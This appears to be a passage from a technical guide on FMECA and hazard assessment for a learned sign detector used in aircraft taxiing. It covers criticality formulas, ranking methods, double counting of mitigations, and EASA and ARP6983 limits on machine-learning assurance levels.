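Terrosi and colleagues mention that a safety monitor may be a person. How much credit a human monitor deserves also depends on which errors the person catches and whether there is enough time.

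A pilot's average performance overstates the coverage if the same conditions make it harder for both the pilot and the camera to see. In the earlier low-sun example, the pilot sees 98.5% of all signs but only 91% of the signs that the component misses, so the coverage is 91%. It may change when the developers retrain the model, and it may fall as the crew come to rely on a system that rarely fails.

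People cannot correct many errors in the time available. Suppose a driver who is not watching the road needs eight seconds to look up, understand the scene and take control. At 50 km/h, the car travels 111 metres in that time. The driver can take over before the car reaches fog that it detected well ahead, but cannot respond in time if the car first detects a pedestrian 15 metres away.

A monitor can make a person more effective. If it detects that low sun is blinding the camera and reports the system as unavailable, the crew know they have to look for signs themselves. The analyst can claim credit for this if the message comes early enough, the crew have a procedure for it, and tests show how often they then see the sign.

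### Hazards that a fallback creates

Stopping is the most common fallback for vehicles, but it is safe only in some places. Terrosi and colleagues note that hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, which they say happens often in road tests of some automated vehicles. A car stopped in a motorway lane remains a hazard until someone moves it.

Suppose the errors a monitor misses cause one serious accident per million hours, but the monitor also stops the car needlessly once every 1,000 hours. If 1 in 100 of those stops leads to a serious accident, the fallback causes one every 100,000 hours, ten times as many as the missed errors. Developers could reduce this risk by making the car slow down gradually or drive onto the hard shoulder, but the car would then need working perception for longer, just after the monitor has rejected its output.

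One condition can also trigger fallbacks in many systems at once. If fog makes every driverless car in a district stop, the cars may block ambulances. An analyst who looked only at a single car would not find this end effect.

Automatic braking to a standstill works well when the taxiing aircraft is on a taxiway. If it is crossing a runway, braking could leave it in the path of a landing aircraft, so the recovery function may have to finish the crossing first. The analyst should therefore give the fallback its own rows, using the same deviations as for the detector: it does not act, it acts when it should not, or it acts too late. Each row needs a severity for each place where the aircraft might stop.

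## Calculating and checking the criticality rating

Once a row has a severity, a failure probability and an agreed credit for each mitigation, the analyst can combine them into a criticality rating. Most engineers start from a formula written for hardware, which needs a few changes to fit a learned model.

### The military formula

Under *MIL-STD-1629*, a failure mode has the criticality number

$$C_m = \beta\,\alpha\,\lambda_p\,t$$

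| Factor | Meaning | Values in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_p$ | How often the part fails in any way | A handbook rate, multiplied by factors for application, environment and quality |
| $\alpha$ | The share of those failures that take this form | 0 to 1; the shares of all the part's failure modes add up to 1 |
| $t$ | How long the part operates in the mission phase | Hours or operating cycles |
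| $\beta$ | The probability that the failure, once it has happened, leads to harm of the stated severity | 1 for an actual loss, between 0.1 and 1 for a probable loss, up to 0.1 for a possible loss, 0 for no effect |

(This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the common-cause factor.)

In the standard's example, a part has a handbook rate of 0.1 failures per million hours. Factors of 1.5 for application, 40 for environment and 1.2 for quality raise the rate to 7.2. Two failure modes with critical effects account for 30% and 20% of the failures. With $\beta$ at 0.5 and a mission phase of one hour, their criticality numbers are 1.08 and 0.72 per million. These add up to 1.80, the part's criticality number for that severity class.

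The sum leaves out the part's third failure mode because its severity is only minor. Criticality numbers from different severity classes should not be added together, since a larger number in a milder class doesn't mean a worse problem. DSI's *FMECA Criticality Report*, a help page for analysis software, warns against even comparing them.

The least reliable factor is usually $\beta$, which the standard leaves to the analyst's judgement. "Possible loss" covers every probability from 1 in 10 down to almost zero, so two careful analysts could choose values a thousandfold apart and both be within the band. The standard therefore treats criticality numbers only as a guide to relative priority.

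### Changing the formula for a model

A detector has no single failure rate that $\alpha$ could divide into shares, because missed signs need a rate per sign and false alerts a rate per hour. The analyst should measure each failure mode separately and drop $\alpha$:

$$C_{\text{missed}} = q\,N\,\beta, \qquad C_{\text{false}} = \lambda\,T\,\beta$$

Here $q$ is the probability of failure per sign, $N$ is the number of signs per taxi operation, $\lambda$ is the rate of false alerts per hour of taxiing, and $T$ is the length of the operation in hours. This departs only slightly from the original, since the military standard already allows operating cycles in place of hours, and PTC's *Failure Mode Criticality*, another software help page, allows a failure probability in place of $\lambda_p t$ when that product is small.

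The environment factor has no equivalent because nobody publishes a multiplier for low sun, so the analyst needs a value of $q$ from tests in low sun.

The analyst can also replace a guessed $\beta$ with a product:

$$\beta = \beta_0\,(1-c_1)(1-c_2)\cdots$$

where $\beta_0$ is the probability of the end effect if nothing intervenes and each $c$ is the coverage of one mitigation. Each coverage figure has to come from the errors that got past the mitigations before it. A reviewer can then question each factor separately, which is impossible with a bare "0.1".

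### Ways of ranking the rows

**The criticality matrix** plots severity on one axis and probability on the other. Entries closer to the corner where both are high take priority. The matrix shows severity separately from probability, and it works with rough bands when there are no data.

The military standard's suggested bands are a poor choice for a model, however, because they measure a failure mode's share of all the item's failures. A mode with more than 20% of them is "frequent", even if the item hardly ever fails. Suppose a component misses a sign in 200 of every million taxi operations and gives a false alert in 1,000. Missed signs account for 17% of the failures and count as "reasonably probable". If false alerts became ten times more common, missed signs would drop to 2% of the failures and count as "occasional", although the component would miss as many signs as before. The formula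 in ReliaWiki's *Criticality Analysis* has the same property because it divides each mode's failure probability by the total for all modes. Bands with fixed limits on failures per operation avoid the problem.

**The risk priority number** is the product of three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means the error is hard to detect. The example below scores two invented errors using the tables in *R&M Failure Modes, Effects (and Criticality) Analyses (FMEA/FMECA)*, part of the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, a British guide to reliability and maintainability.

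| Error | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can kill; happens on 1 demand in 100,000 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |
| Slight nuisance; happens on 1 demand in 10 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 189 |

A team that works down the list would deal with the nuisance first. The scores are ordinal, so they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily 3.3 times worse. Lowering the occurrence score from 3 to 2 represents a tenfold drop in the failure rate, as does lowering it from 2 to 1, but the first change cuts the product by a third and the second halves it. Occurrence scores of 4, 5 and 6 all represent the same rate.

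The detection score can hide a fatal error in the same way. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure scored 10, 8 and 3 with one scored 3, 8 and 10. Both products are 240, yet the first failure can kill the customer and the second is a minor annoyance. Car makers knew about this weakness, and their older practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores.

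**Action priority** has replaced the risk priority number in the joint handbook of the American and German car industries (AIAG, 2019; VDA QMC, *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook*, 2023). SAE International's *J1739* (2021) also introduced it. The team looks up the severity, occurrence and detection scores in a table, which gives a priority of high, medium or low. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must recommend an action or document why the present controls are good enough, according to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*.

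This is an improvement, but the result is still one of three words, so it can't show whether the rate of missed signs is within a limit set per million operations. The scores also have to come from the handbook's own scales, because "detection 7" may mean something else in another manual. The British manual's scale measures how well alarms and built-in tests reveal a failure. According to a correction sheet from AIAG (2020), the car industry's design scale instead measures how mature a test method is and whether the test comes early enough before production. That scale doesn't cover runtime monitors, which the handbook rates in a separate supplement on monitoring and system response.

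For safety rows, the analyst should calculate a criticality number, compare it with a limit for the row's severity class, and use the matrix for an overview. Action priority is useful for deciding what the design team does next, but the risk priority number is best avoided.

### The completed worksheet

The table applies the formula to a missed sign and a false alert, with no credit for mitigation. The calculation uses the pessimistic assumption that an aircraft enters the restricted area whenever nobody notices the sign.

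| Column | Missed sign | False alert |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 30 knots, approaching a one-way taxiway with traffic coming the other way | Clear taxiway, a crew member standing in the cabin |
| End effect | Collision, if the crew also miss the sign (double failure) | Crew brake hard; the person standing falls and has a minor injury |
| Severity, on the Department of Defense scale | Catastrophic | Marginal |
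| Failure rate | 2 per 10,000 signs (Pai's budget) | 6 per 1,000 hours of taxiing (invented) |
| Exposure per taxi operation | 1 sign (from Pai's average) | 10 minutes (invented) |
| Failures per million operations | 200 | 1,000 |
| $\beta_0$ | 1 in 100 (invented) | 1 in 50 (invented) |
| Criticality per million operations | 2 | 20 |

The words "double failure" are there because the military standard requires the analyst to mark any end effect that needs two failures.

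The two mitigations are the pilot and a hypothetical alert based on satellite position and the airport map. The example assumes that the alert is installed and always running. The criticality figures are again per million taxi operations.

| Failure mode | No mitigation | Pilot | Criticality after pilot | Map-based alert | Criticality after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed sign | 2 | Sees 91% of the signs that the component misses (from the invented low-sun figures) | 0.18 | Warns in time in 90% of the remaining cases (invented) | 0.018 |
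| False alert | 20 | Sees that the taxiway is clear and brakes gently half the time (invented) | 10 | No credit | 10 |

The map-based alert gets no credit in the second row because the crew get a warning if either system gives one, so it can't suppress a false alert from the camera. It will also produce false alerts of its own, which need another row.

The analyst can rank a catastrophic row against a marginal one by dividing each criticality number by the highest acceptable value for its class. With invented limits of 0.1 per million operations for catastrophic effects and 20 per million for marginal ones, the missed sign is at 18% of its limit and the false alert is at 50%, so the false alert is closer to being unacceptable. This method puts more weight on the absolute numbers than the military standard recommends, so the ranking is only as reliable as the inputs. The analyst still has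 to use the fault tree to show that the whole system meets its limit.

If the map-based alert were only planned, the analyst would have to use the value one column earlier, which would put the missed sign at 1.8 times its limit and rank it first. AIAG's correction sheet treats action priority the same way. If the team has taken no action, the risk has not changed and the priority stays the same.

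### Testing the ranking

The rate of false alerts is the least certain of the invented inputs. Pai does not give one, and the true rate depends on reflections and other objects that nobody has counted. The probability of missing a sign is only slightly more certain, because 2 in 10,000 is a requirement, not a test result. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, with both mitigations in place.

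| Change | Missed sign, share of limit | False alert, share of limit | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 50% | False alert |
| False alerts ten times rarer | 18% | 5% | Missed sign |
| False alerts ten times more frequent | 18% | 500% | False alert |
| 1% of signs are hard to detect, as in the earlier example | 600% | 50% | Missed sign |

The ranking is not reliable, because it reverses if false alerts are about a third as frequent as assumed, or if the component misses more than about 5.6 signs in 10,000. The last row of the table is probably too optimistic, because a pilot is also likely to overlook a sign with faded paint. The team should record the order as unknown until someone measures both rates. If it must choose before then, it should start with the missed sign, because that is the error that can kill people.

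Service records won't fairly settle whether false alerts or missed signs are the bigger problem, because they will overrepresent false alerts. *Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis*, a teaching text, distinguishes hidden failures from evident ones, using the example of a valve that releases air to brake a train. A valve that can't open is a hidden failure because nobody knows until someone needs it, while a valve that opens by mistake is an evident one because the train brakes. Likewise, crews will report false alerts, but a missed sign will go unrecorded unless a pilot sees the sign and notices that no alert came.

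### Counting the pilot twice

Pai keeps a minor rating for a malfunction of the alert, which already includes credit for the pilot's own monitoring. In the aviation guidance that Pai quotes, "minor" covers effects such as a slight reduction in safety margins or slightly more work for the crew. A missing alert fits that description only because the pilot is also looking for signs.

An analyst can account for the pilot in the severity or in the probability, but not in both:

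| Where the pilot counts | End effect and severity | Probability of the end effect after a missed sign | Criticality per million operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | Crew lose one layer of protection; minor | 1 | 200 |
| Probability only | Collision; catastrophic | 0.01 × 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Both (wrong) | Crew lose one layer of protection; minor | 0.09 | 18 |

Every missed sign removes a layer of protection, whether or not the pilot is looking, so the probability of that end effect is 1. The 0.09 is the probability of a different end effect, in which the aircraft enters the restricted area. The wrong version looks plausible because each entry is defensible by itself.

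Pai avoids the mistake by leaving the pilot out of the fault tree. The mistake would make the component seem eleven times better than its budget. The developers might then ask to relax the requirement from 2 missed signs in 10,000 to 22. With the other inputs unchanged, the rate in the collision row would rise to 0.2 per million operations, twice its limit, even with the map-based alert working.

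The easiest way to find double counting is to read the reason for the severity class and strike out every person or device it mentions. If any of them also appears in a mitigation column, one of the two credits must be removed.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer rarely has time to redo the analysis, but many of the faults leave a visible mark in the worksheet.

| Symptom in the worksheet | Probable fault | What to ask for |
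|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic" or "minor" with no speed, place or traffic | Severity without a scenario | A row for each scenario class |
| A severity number with no named scale | Reader may take it backwards | The scale. Class 1 is the most severe in the military standard, but in a British standard the order is reversed, as the UK Ministry of Defence notes |
| "0.0002" with nothing after it | Rate without a unit | "Per sign", "per taxi operation" or "per hour of taxiing", and the conversion |
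| A failure probability exactly equal to the requirement | Budget entered as if it were a measurement | Test results on whole approaches |
| A number of errors from service, with no hours or signs beside it | A count presented as a rate | The exposure over which the errors occurred |
| Two channels' failure rates multiplied together | Independence without joint data | Counts of joint failures, split by condition |
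| A coverage figure older than the model, or with no version number | Coverage measured on another model | A new test of the model and monitor together |
| The same mitigation in the severity rationale and the probability | Double counting | Removal of one credit |
| A lower rating beside an action with no completion date | Credit for a plan | The present rating |
| A backup in a mitigation column, but no row for its own failure | Backup assumed perfect | Rows for the backup and for the switch to it |
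| $\beta$ of 0.1 or 0.5 in every row | Guesswork | The separate factors behind each value |
| One total for all severity classes | Criticality numbers added across classes | A total for each class |
| A catastrophic row with empty remarks | No case for accepting the risk | The design features, tests, inspections and service history that justify it |

Even the British manual's occurrence table lists failure rates, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1}$, without a unit, so the rates in the two-row example above are assumed to be per demand.

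The *Space Vehicle FMECA Guide*, written for unmanned spacecraft, advises engineers to look for failures that would prevent the system from using its backup. If the map-based alert draws power from the detector's computer, one failure disables both, and the 90% credit no longer applies.

The service history in the last row of the checklist needs careful scrutiny when the component is a network. A valve's record in an older aircraft is good evidence about a new valve of the same type, but a previous version of a network is much weaker evidence about its successor, because the two may fail on different signs.

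### When to reopen the worksheet

The traditional rule is to repeat the analysis for the part of the design that has changed. The *Space Vehicle FMECA Guide* adds that engineers must carry the new results up through every higher level, and that a change-control board should make sure they do. The changed part is easy to identify when it is a valve, but retraining a network may change its output for any input, so the analyst can't keep the old failure rates even for the signs that the developers didn't mean to affect.

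| Change | Reopen | May stand after a check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Failure rates and error durations in every row that starts with a model output; joint failures with other channels; coverage of monitors, map and pilot | Scenarios, severity classes and propagation rules, if the outputs and thresholds are the same |
| New or moved camera | Everything listed for a retrained model, even if the network is the same; rows for the camera itself; image rate and detection distance | Severity classes, if the time left to respond is no shorter |
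| Wider operational design domain | Scenarios and severity; number of signs per operation; failure rates in the new conditions; every mitigation in those conditions | Propagation rules; results for the old conditions, kept separate |

The last change, in intended use, is the easiest to miss because the product itself stays the same. If an airline starts to taxi at night, the model's version number doesn't change, but visibility is worse for both the pilot and the camera, so the 91% no longer applies. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems therefore requires an update after a change in either the product or its intended use.

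Smaller changes can also affect the rating. A new confirmation threshold changes both rows, usually in opposite directions. Switching on automatic braking does not change the false-alert rate, but it removes the pilot's chance to brake gently. That was the false-alert row's only mitigation, so the row may need a higher severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats evidence as expired whenever the model or the tools around it change, and calls for new tests of the affected parts.

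As airports repaint signs, put up new buildings and change their traffic, the mix of images drifts away from the one in the tests, with no single date marking the change. Pai therefore ties a failure probability to a period in which the analyst can expect the mix to stay stable. The worksheet needs an expiry date for each rate as well as a model version. On that date, the analyst can compare recent recordings with the test conditions and either renew the rate or measure it again.

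## Hazard assessment and assurance levels for machine learning in aviation

An FMECA starts with a part and works up to the aircraft. Civil aviation also requires a **functional hazard assessment** (FHA), which works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with something the aircraft does, such as braking or warning the crew, and asks what would happen if the aircraft failed to do it or did it wrongly. The answer determines how often the parts that carry out the function may fail and how rigorously engineers must develop them. European regulators currently decide whether to consider a learned model at all based on the rigor required.

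### Starting from functions

For each aircraft function, such as warning the crew of restricted areas during taxiing, the analyst considers loss and malfunction in each phase of flight, and whether the crew would notice. The analyst doesn't need to know whether a camera or a map provides the warning. The next step is to describe the effects on the aircraft, crew and passengers and choose a severity class. The result is a list of failure conditions, such as "alert lost, crew unaware".

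Considering each phase of flight can reveal hazards missing from a worksheet. Suppose an aircraft brakes automatically when it detects a no-entry sign. At taxiing speed, a false detection jolts the passengers. If the function stays active during take-off, the same error could brake an aircraft that is about to leave the ground. An analyst who traced the detector's errors only through taxiing would not rate this case, but a functional hazard assessment (FHA) of the braking function has to cover take-off.

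Comparing the worksheet's end effects with the FHA's failure conditions helps check both analyses. If an end effect matches no failure condition, either the FHA omits a hazard or the trace is wrong. If no row leads to a particular failure condition, the worksheet may lack a failure mode. The condition may also arise only from a combination of failures, or when every output meets its requirement, as with the sign hidden until the last 40 metres.

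### Severity classes, probabilities and levels

These are the conventional values for large aircraft:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few people seriously or fatally injured | 1 in 10 million | B |
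| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra work; discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The last two columns deal with different problems. The probability limits random failures, and the assurance level governs the search for mistakes in development. Pai points out that only the severity class connects the two. Level C therefore doesn't mean that software fails less than once in 100,000 hours. Pai expects regulators to require both a level and a probability for a learned component.

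Smaller aircraft have looser limits. For the lightest single-engined aeroplanes, FAA guidance allows a catastrophic failure condition once in a million flight hours and requires only assurance level C.

### From the aircraft to the item

Two guidelines from SAE International describe the work. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A covers the safety assessment that accompanies it:

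1. An FHA of the whole aircraft lists its failure conditions.
2. A preliminary aircraft assessment checks whether the planned division of functions among systems could meet the limits.
3. An FHA of each system repeats the first step at a lower level.
4. A preliminary system assessment tests the proposed architecture, often with a fault tree. It gives each part a probability budget, an assurance level and any requirement to be independent of other parts.
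5. Engineers develop the parts. They validate the requirements (check that they are the right ones) and verify the product (check that it meets them).
6. A final assessment of each system, and then of the aircraft, compares the finished design with the limits. The failure rates from the FMEA or FMECA enter here.

Alongside these steps, analysts look for common causes, such as a fire that damages two channels in the same compartment or a design mistake that both channels share.

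The guidelines assign assurance levels both to functions and to **items**, the pieces of software or hardware that help carry them out. An item's level, called the item development assurance level (IDAL), may be lower than the function's if the architecture contains other protection. The limits on machine learning mostly apply to items.

### The sign alert with and without a pilot

The sign alert is rated minor because the pilot's lookout remains the primary barrier, so a missing alert removes only an extra layer of protection. The function therefore needs only assurance level D and a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

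Without a pilot, a missed sign could lead straight to a collision. Suppose the analyst rates that collision as catastrophic, the aircraft meets two signs per flight, and one missed sign in 100 ends in a collision. Under the FAA's rule for risks confined to one phase of flight, the component could miss only one sign in 20 million, a limit 4,000 times stricter than Pai's budget. Testers would need about 60 million approaches without a miss to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. If the analyst rated the collision as hazardous instead, the component could miss one sign in 200,000, and testers would need about 600,000 approaches without a miss.

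The rating can also change while the pilot is still on board. If an airline allows crews to taxi in fog too thick to see the signs in time because the aircraft has the alert, the alert becomes the primary barrier. Its minor rating then no longer holds, even though the equipment is the same. The analyst should therefore record the operating procedure the rating depends on.

### EASA's steps for a learned component

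In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper*, non-binding guidance on machine-learning systems that assist people or act under their oversight. It keeps the usual safety assessment and adds steps where a machine-learning model needs them. EASA's overall criterion is that a machine-learning system should pose no more risk than an equivalent conventional one.

The first addition is to define **performance metrics** from which the analyst can estimate the probability of each failure mode. Overall accuracy is not enough for this, because if 1% of images show a sign, a detector that never reports one is right 99% of the time. The sign detector needs at least two metrics, the share of signs it fails to confirm and the number of false alerts per hour of taxiing. EASA wants the resulting probabilities to be conservative, and acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in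 machine learning to safety analysis is difficult.

An ML component may also receive inputs from outside the conditions its developers built it for. EASA distinguishes the ML component's operational design domain (ODD) from the whole system's operational domain (OD). Suppose the sign detector's ODD covers only daylight, while the system's OD includes night. At dusk, the system must detect that the images are outside the ODD and switch to another function, such as the map-based alert. If the system has no map of the airport, operating there at night is outside the OD too. The system can't do its job in that case, so it must tell the crew, who need a procedure to follow.

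Detecting the boundary is fairly easy when the inputs are a few numbers, such as speed and height. It is much harder with images, for which EASA suggests a separate function to check for any that are unlike the training data. The analyst has to give that function its own coverage figure, as with any runtime monitor.

EASA then asks for a list of the sources of uncertainty, sorted into two kinds. **Epistemic** uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a training set with few faded signs, and developers can reduce it by adding suitable data. **Aleatory** uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as camera noise. Developers should reduce it as far as practicable, and the analyst should assess the remainder at system level. The two kinds can overlap. EASA counts noisy labels as aleatory, although having people check the labels would remove many of the mistakes.

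### Margins for new data

A model usually makes more errors on new data than on the data it learned from. EASA calls the two error rates out-of-sample and in-sample error, and the difference between them is the generalisation gap. If the developers can put an upper bound $g$ on that gap, the analyst can plan for

$$E_{\text{out}} \le E_{\text{in}} + g$$

If the sign detector misses 9% of training images and the bound is 2 percentage points, the analyst should assume a miss rate of 11%. If the images are independent, the binomial formula used earlier gives 9.3 missed signs in 100,000 instead of 2.5, which is still within the budget of 20. If the bound were 5 points, the assumed miss rate would be 14% and the component could miss 44 signs in 100,000, more than twice the budget. EASA would then expect the developers either to constrain the learning process so that they can prove a tighter bound,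 or to change the system.

The order of the calculation matters. EASA places the analysis of post-processing after the margin, and the sign detector shows why. The confirmation step turns 22% more missed images into 3.7 times as many missed signs, so an analyst who added 22% to the final figure would allow far too little. (Misses that cluster would make both figures worse.)

EASA also warns that these errors are averages, so developers have to look for regions of the ODD with unusually high errors and deal with them, for example by restricting where the system may operate.

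If the design relies on two independent channels, EASA asks for a check that their errors are uncorrelated. The check requires the counts of joint failures described earlier.

### Monitoring in service

The assessment continues after approval. EASA asks the applicant to decide in advance which data to record, what values to expect, over what period to compare the two, and what threshold should trigger action. The comparison is meant to detect falling performance and to check design assumptions, such as the mix of conditions in the operational design domain (ODD).

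A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making four flights a day with two signs per flight, would encounter 24,000 signs in 30 days. At Pai's budget, the component would miss about five of them. If the operator investigates whenever there are ten or more misses in a month, a component that meets the budget will trigger an investigation by chance about once in 40 months. If the true miss rate doubles, the operator will have about a 50% chance of investigating in any given month. Counting misses over a longer period would separate the two rates more clearly but leave a worse detector in service for longer.

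These figures assume that the operator learns of every miss, which requires someone to compare the recordings with a map of each airport's signs. The calculation also treats misses as independent, but ten misses of one faded sign call for a different response from ten misses at ten airports.

### Where the regulators stop

EASA will initially accept a learned component only if none of the items inside it needs level A or B. A draft standard for learned systems, which has the number ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has the same airborne limit. The standards bodies presented it to the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides from August of that year. (EUROCAE is the European organisation for aviation equipment standards.)

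The limits differ for ground-based air traffic systems, which use two other scales. The software assurance level (SWAL) has four levels, and the assurance level (AL) has six. Level 1 is the strictest on both.

| | Strictest airborne level accepted | Strictest SWAL accepted | Strictest AL accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 2, learning from labelled examples | C | 3 | 4 |
| EASA Issue 2, learning without labels | D | 4 | 5 |
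| ED-324/ARP6983, draft of August 2025 | C | 2 | 3 |

The draft standard is one step more permissive than EASA on both ground scales. Engineers usually treat AL 3 as the counterpart of airborne level C, so the draft's limit is roughly the same in the air and on the ground, while EASA's is stricter on the ground. A company developing an AL 3 tool for air traffic controllers could follow the draft in full and still be outside what EASA says it will accept.

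The draft covers only models that are trained on labelled examples before entering service and don't change afterwards. It leaves out information security and human factors. According to the slides, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but safety in machine learning depends on performance at set thresholds. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold. A sign detector that misses one image in ten can meet its threshold, so the fault tree still needs to include a qualified model's error rate.

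The effect of capping the assurance level also depends on the aircraft. A cap at level C should exclude very little on the lightest aeroplanes, where level C is enough even for a catastrophic failure condition.

### Putting a learned function inside a more critical system

A cap on the assurance level of machine-learning items doesn't exclude machine learning from every critical system. If several independent parts would all have to fail before the failure condition occurs, the conventional guidelines allow some of them a lower level. An error in a lower-level part must not be able to cause, by itself, an effect more severe than that part's level permits.

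| Failure condition | Levels of the independent parts | Place for a learned item at level C |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | One at A, the others at C or higher | As one of the others |
| Catastrophic | Two at B, any others at C or higher | Only as a third part |
| Hazardous | One at B, the others at D or higher | As one of the others |
| Hazardous | Two at C, any others at D or higher | As any part |

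A self-taxiing aircraft could use the first option. A learned function at level C steers, while a conventional monitor and braking function at level A keep the aircraft out of restricted areas. The ACAS Xu hybrid also combines a network with a conventional check, but its network's errors are known in advance.

EASA forbids any reduction of assurance level for items inside an ML component. If the component needs level B, the developers can't build it from two level C networks and argue that each protects against the other. EASA does allow different levels for separate ML components in the same system. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aircraft and equipment companies, interpret the rule broadly to mean that a learned element gets no reduction merely for being part of a larger system. An applicant who hopes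 to use one of the options above should therefore agree on the interpretation with EASA before choosing the final architecture.

The architectural route works only where the conventional part of the system can prevent the harm. When a learned function malfunctions, a monitor usually switches it off, which turns the malfunction into a loss of function. This helps a taxiing aircraft, which can stop, but not one that loses guidance a few metres above the runway. In that case, the conventional part must be able to complete the landing or climb away. If it can always do so safely, the learned function contributes more to efficiency or comfort than to safety.

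Perception is the hardest case, because a conventional monitor often has no independent way to check a network's output from an image. A second network used as the monitor would need the same high assurance level as the conventional one it replaces, which the cap rules out. The last option in the table, with two learned parts at level C, appears to be allowed, but it depends on evidence that the two seldom fail together, which is hard to get when failures are rare.

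### The rules in late 2026

ED-324/ARP6983 is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the target publication date in the August 2025 schedule was June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027. The final limits could differ from those in the 2025 draft.

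EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It drew up the proposal's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. In Halldale's article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that the proposal initially limits the criticality of AI systems and forbids them to keep learning in service. A second proposal is to connect this general framework to existing aviation regulations. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that it would come in 2026. A paper EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities lists the first proposal but not the second among the agency's recent work, which suggests that the second had not yet appeared.

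On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the *Concept Paper*, with comments open until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Issue 2 doesn't cover advanced automation, so a sign detector without a pilot would fall outside its scope even if the detector's assurance level were low enough.

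The FAA's 2024 roadmap, by contrast, doesn't prescribe detailed rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025) describe an approach that starts from individual applications, with the applicant and the FAA agreeing on the necessary evidence in an "issue paper". Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude and replaces a slower algorithm. The function needs only level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, but the network still had to meet the usual requirements.

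According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard focuses too much on the development process at the expense of the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the ODD, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. This would help the FMECA analyst, who needs measured error rates and can't derive them from a record of good development practice. EASA is mainly worried about whether the standard will be ready in time to support its rules. If the two regulators don't agree, a manufacturer may have to certify the same function twice.

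### Is the cap justified?

EASA attributes the cap to limited operating experience and the current lack of methods for meeting some of its objectives at the highest levels. The lack of methods is the more serious problem. For conventional software, higher levels require tests to exercise the code more thoroughly. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also take every branch, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input activates all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Much of what distinguishes level A from level C therefore has no meaningful equivalent for a neural network.

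Operating experience can't supply the missing assurance evidence at level A. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 3 million hours annually, so it would need about ten years without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below the hazardous limit of 1 in 10 million hours. Showing the same for the catastrophic limit would take 1,000 years, and retraining the model would invalidate most of the hours already accumulated.

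The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants even stricter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use on board. This would exclude functions that EASA is prepared to consider, such as automatic actions the pilot can override.

The main argument against the cap is that it may keep out systems that would save lives. Suppose crews enter restricted areas on 10 of every million flights. A learned function prevents nine of these errors but causes one new error on every 10 million flights. The total falls from 10 to 1.1 per million, yet a hazard assessment limited to failures would include only the 0.1 per million that the function causes. EASA accepts that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods can't. mefby's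 *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that the proposed Issue 3 would lower the required level by one step for a proven net benefit, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. That report needs checking against EASA's text before an applicant relies on it.

This objection is weaker for warning systems than it appears. An alert that supports an attentive crew usually has a mild failure condition, as the sign alert does, so the cap doesn't affect it. The cap mainly blocks functions that act on their own or replace the crew, and their claimed benefit depends on the same rare failures that nobody can yet measure.

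A better objection is that the cap is the same for very different networks. A small network with a few numerical inputs, which engineers have checked against a complete table of correct answers, has the same limit as a network that interprets camera images. Yet the evidence for the small network can be stronger than the evidence for much conventional software. A limit based on evidence would allow the small network a higher assurance level, but regulators would then have to judge each network separately, as the FAA already does with its issue papers.
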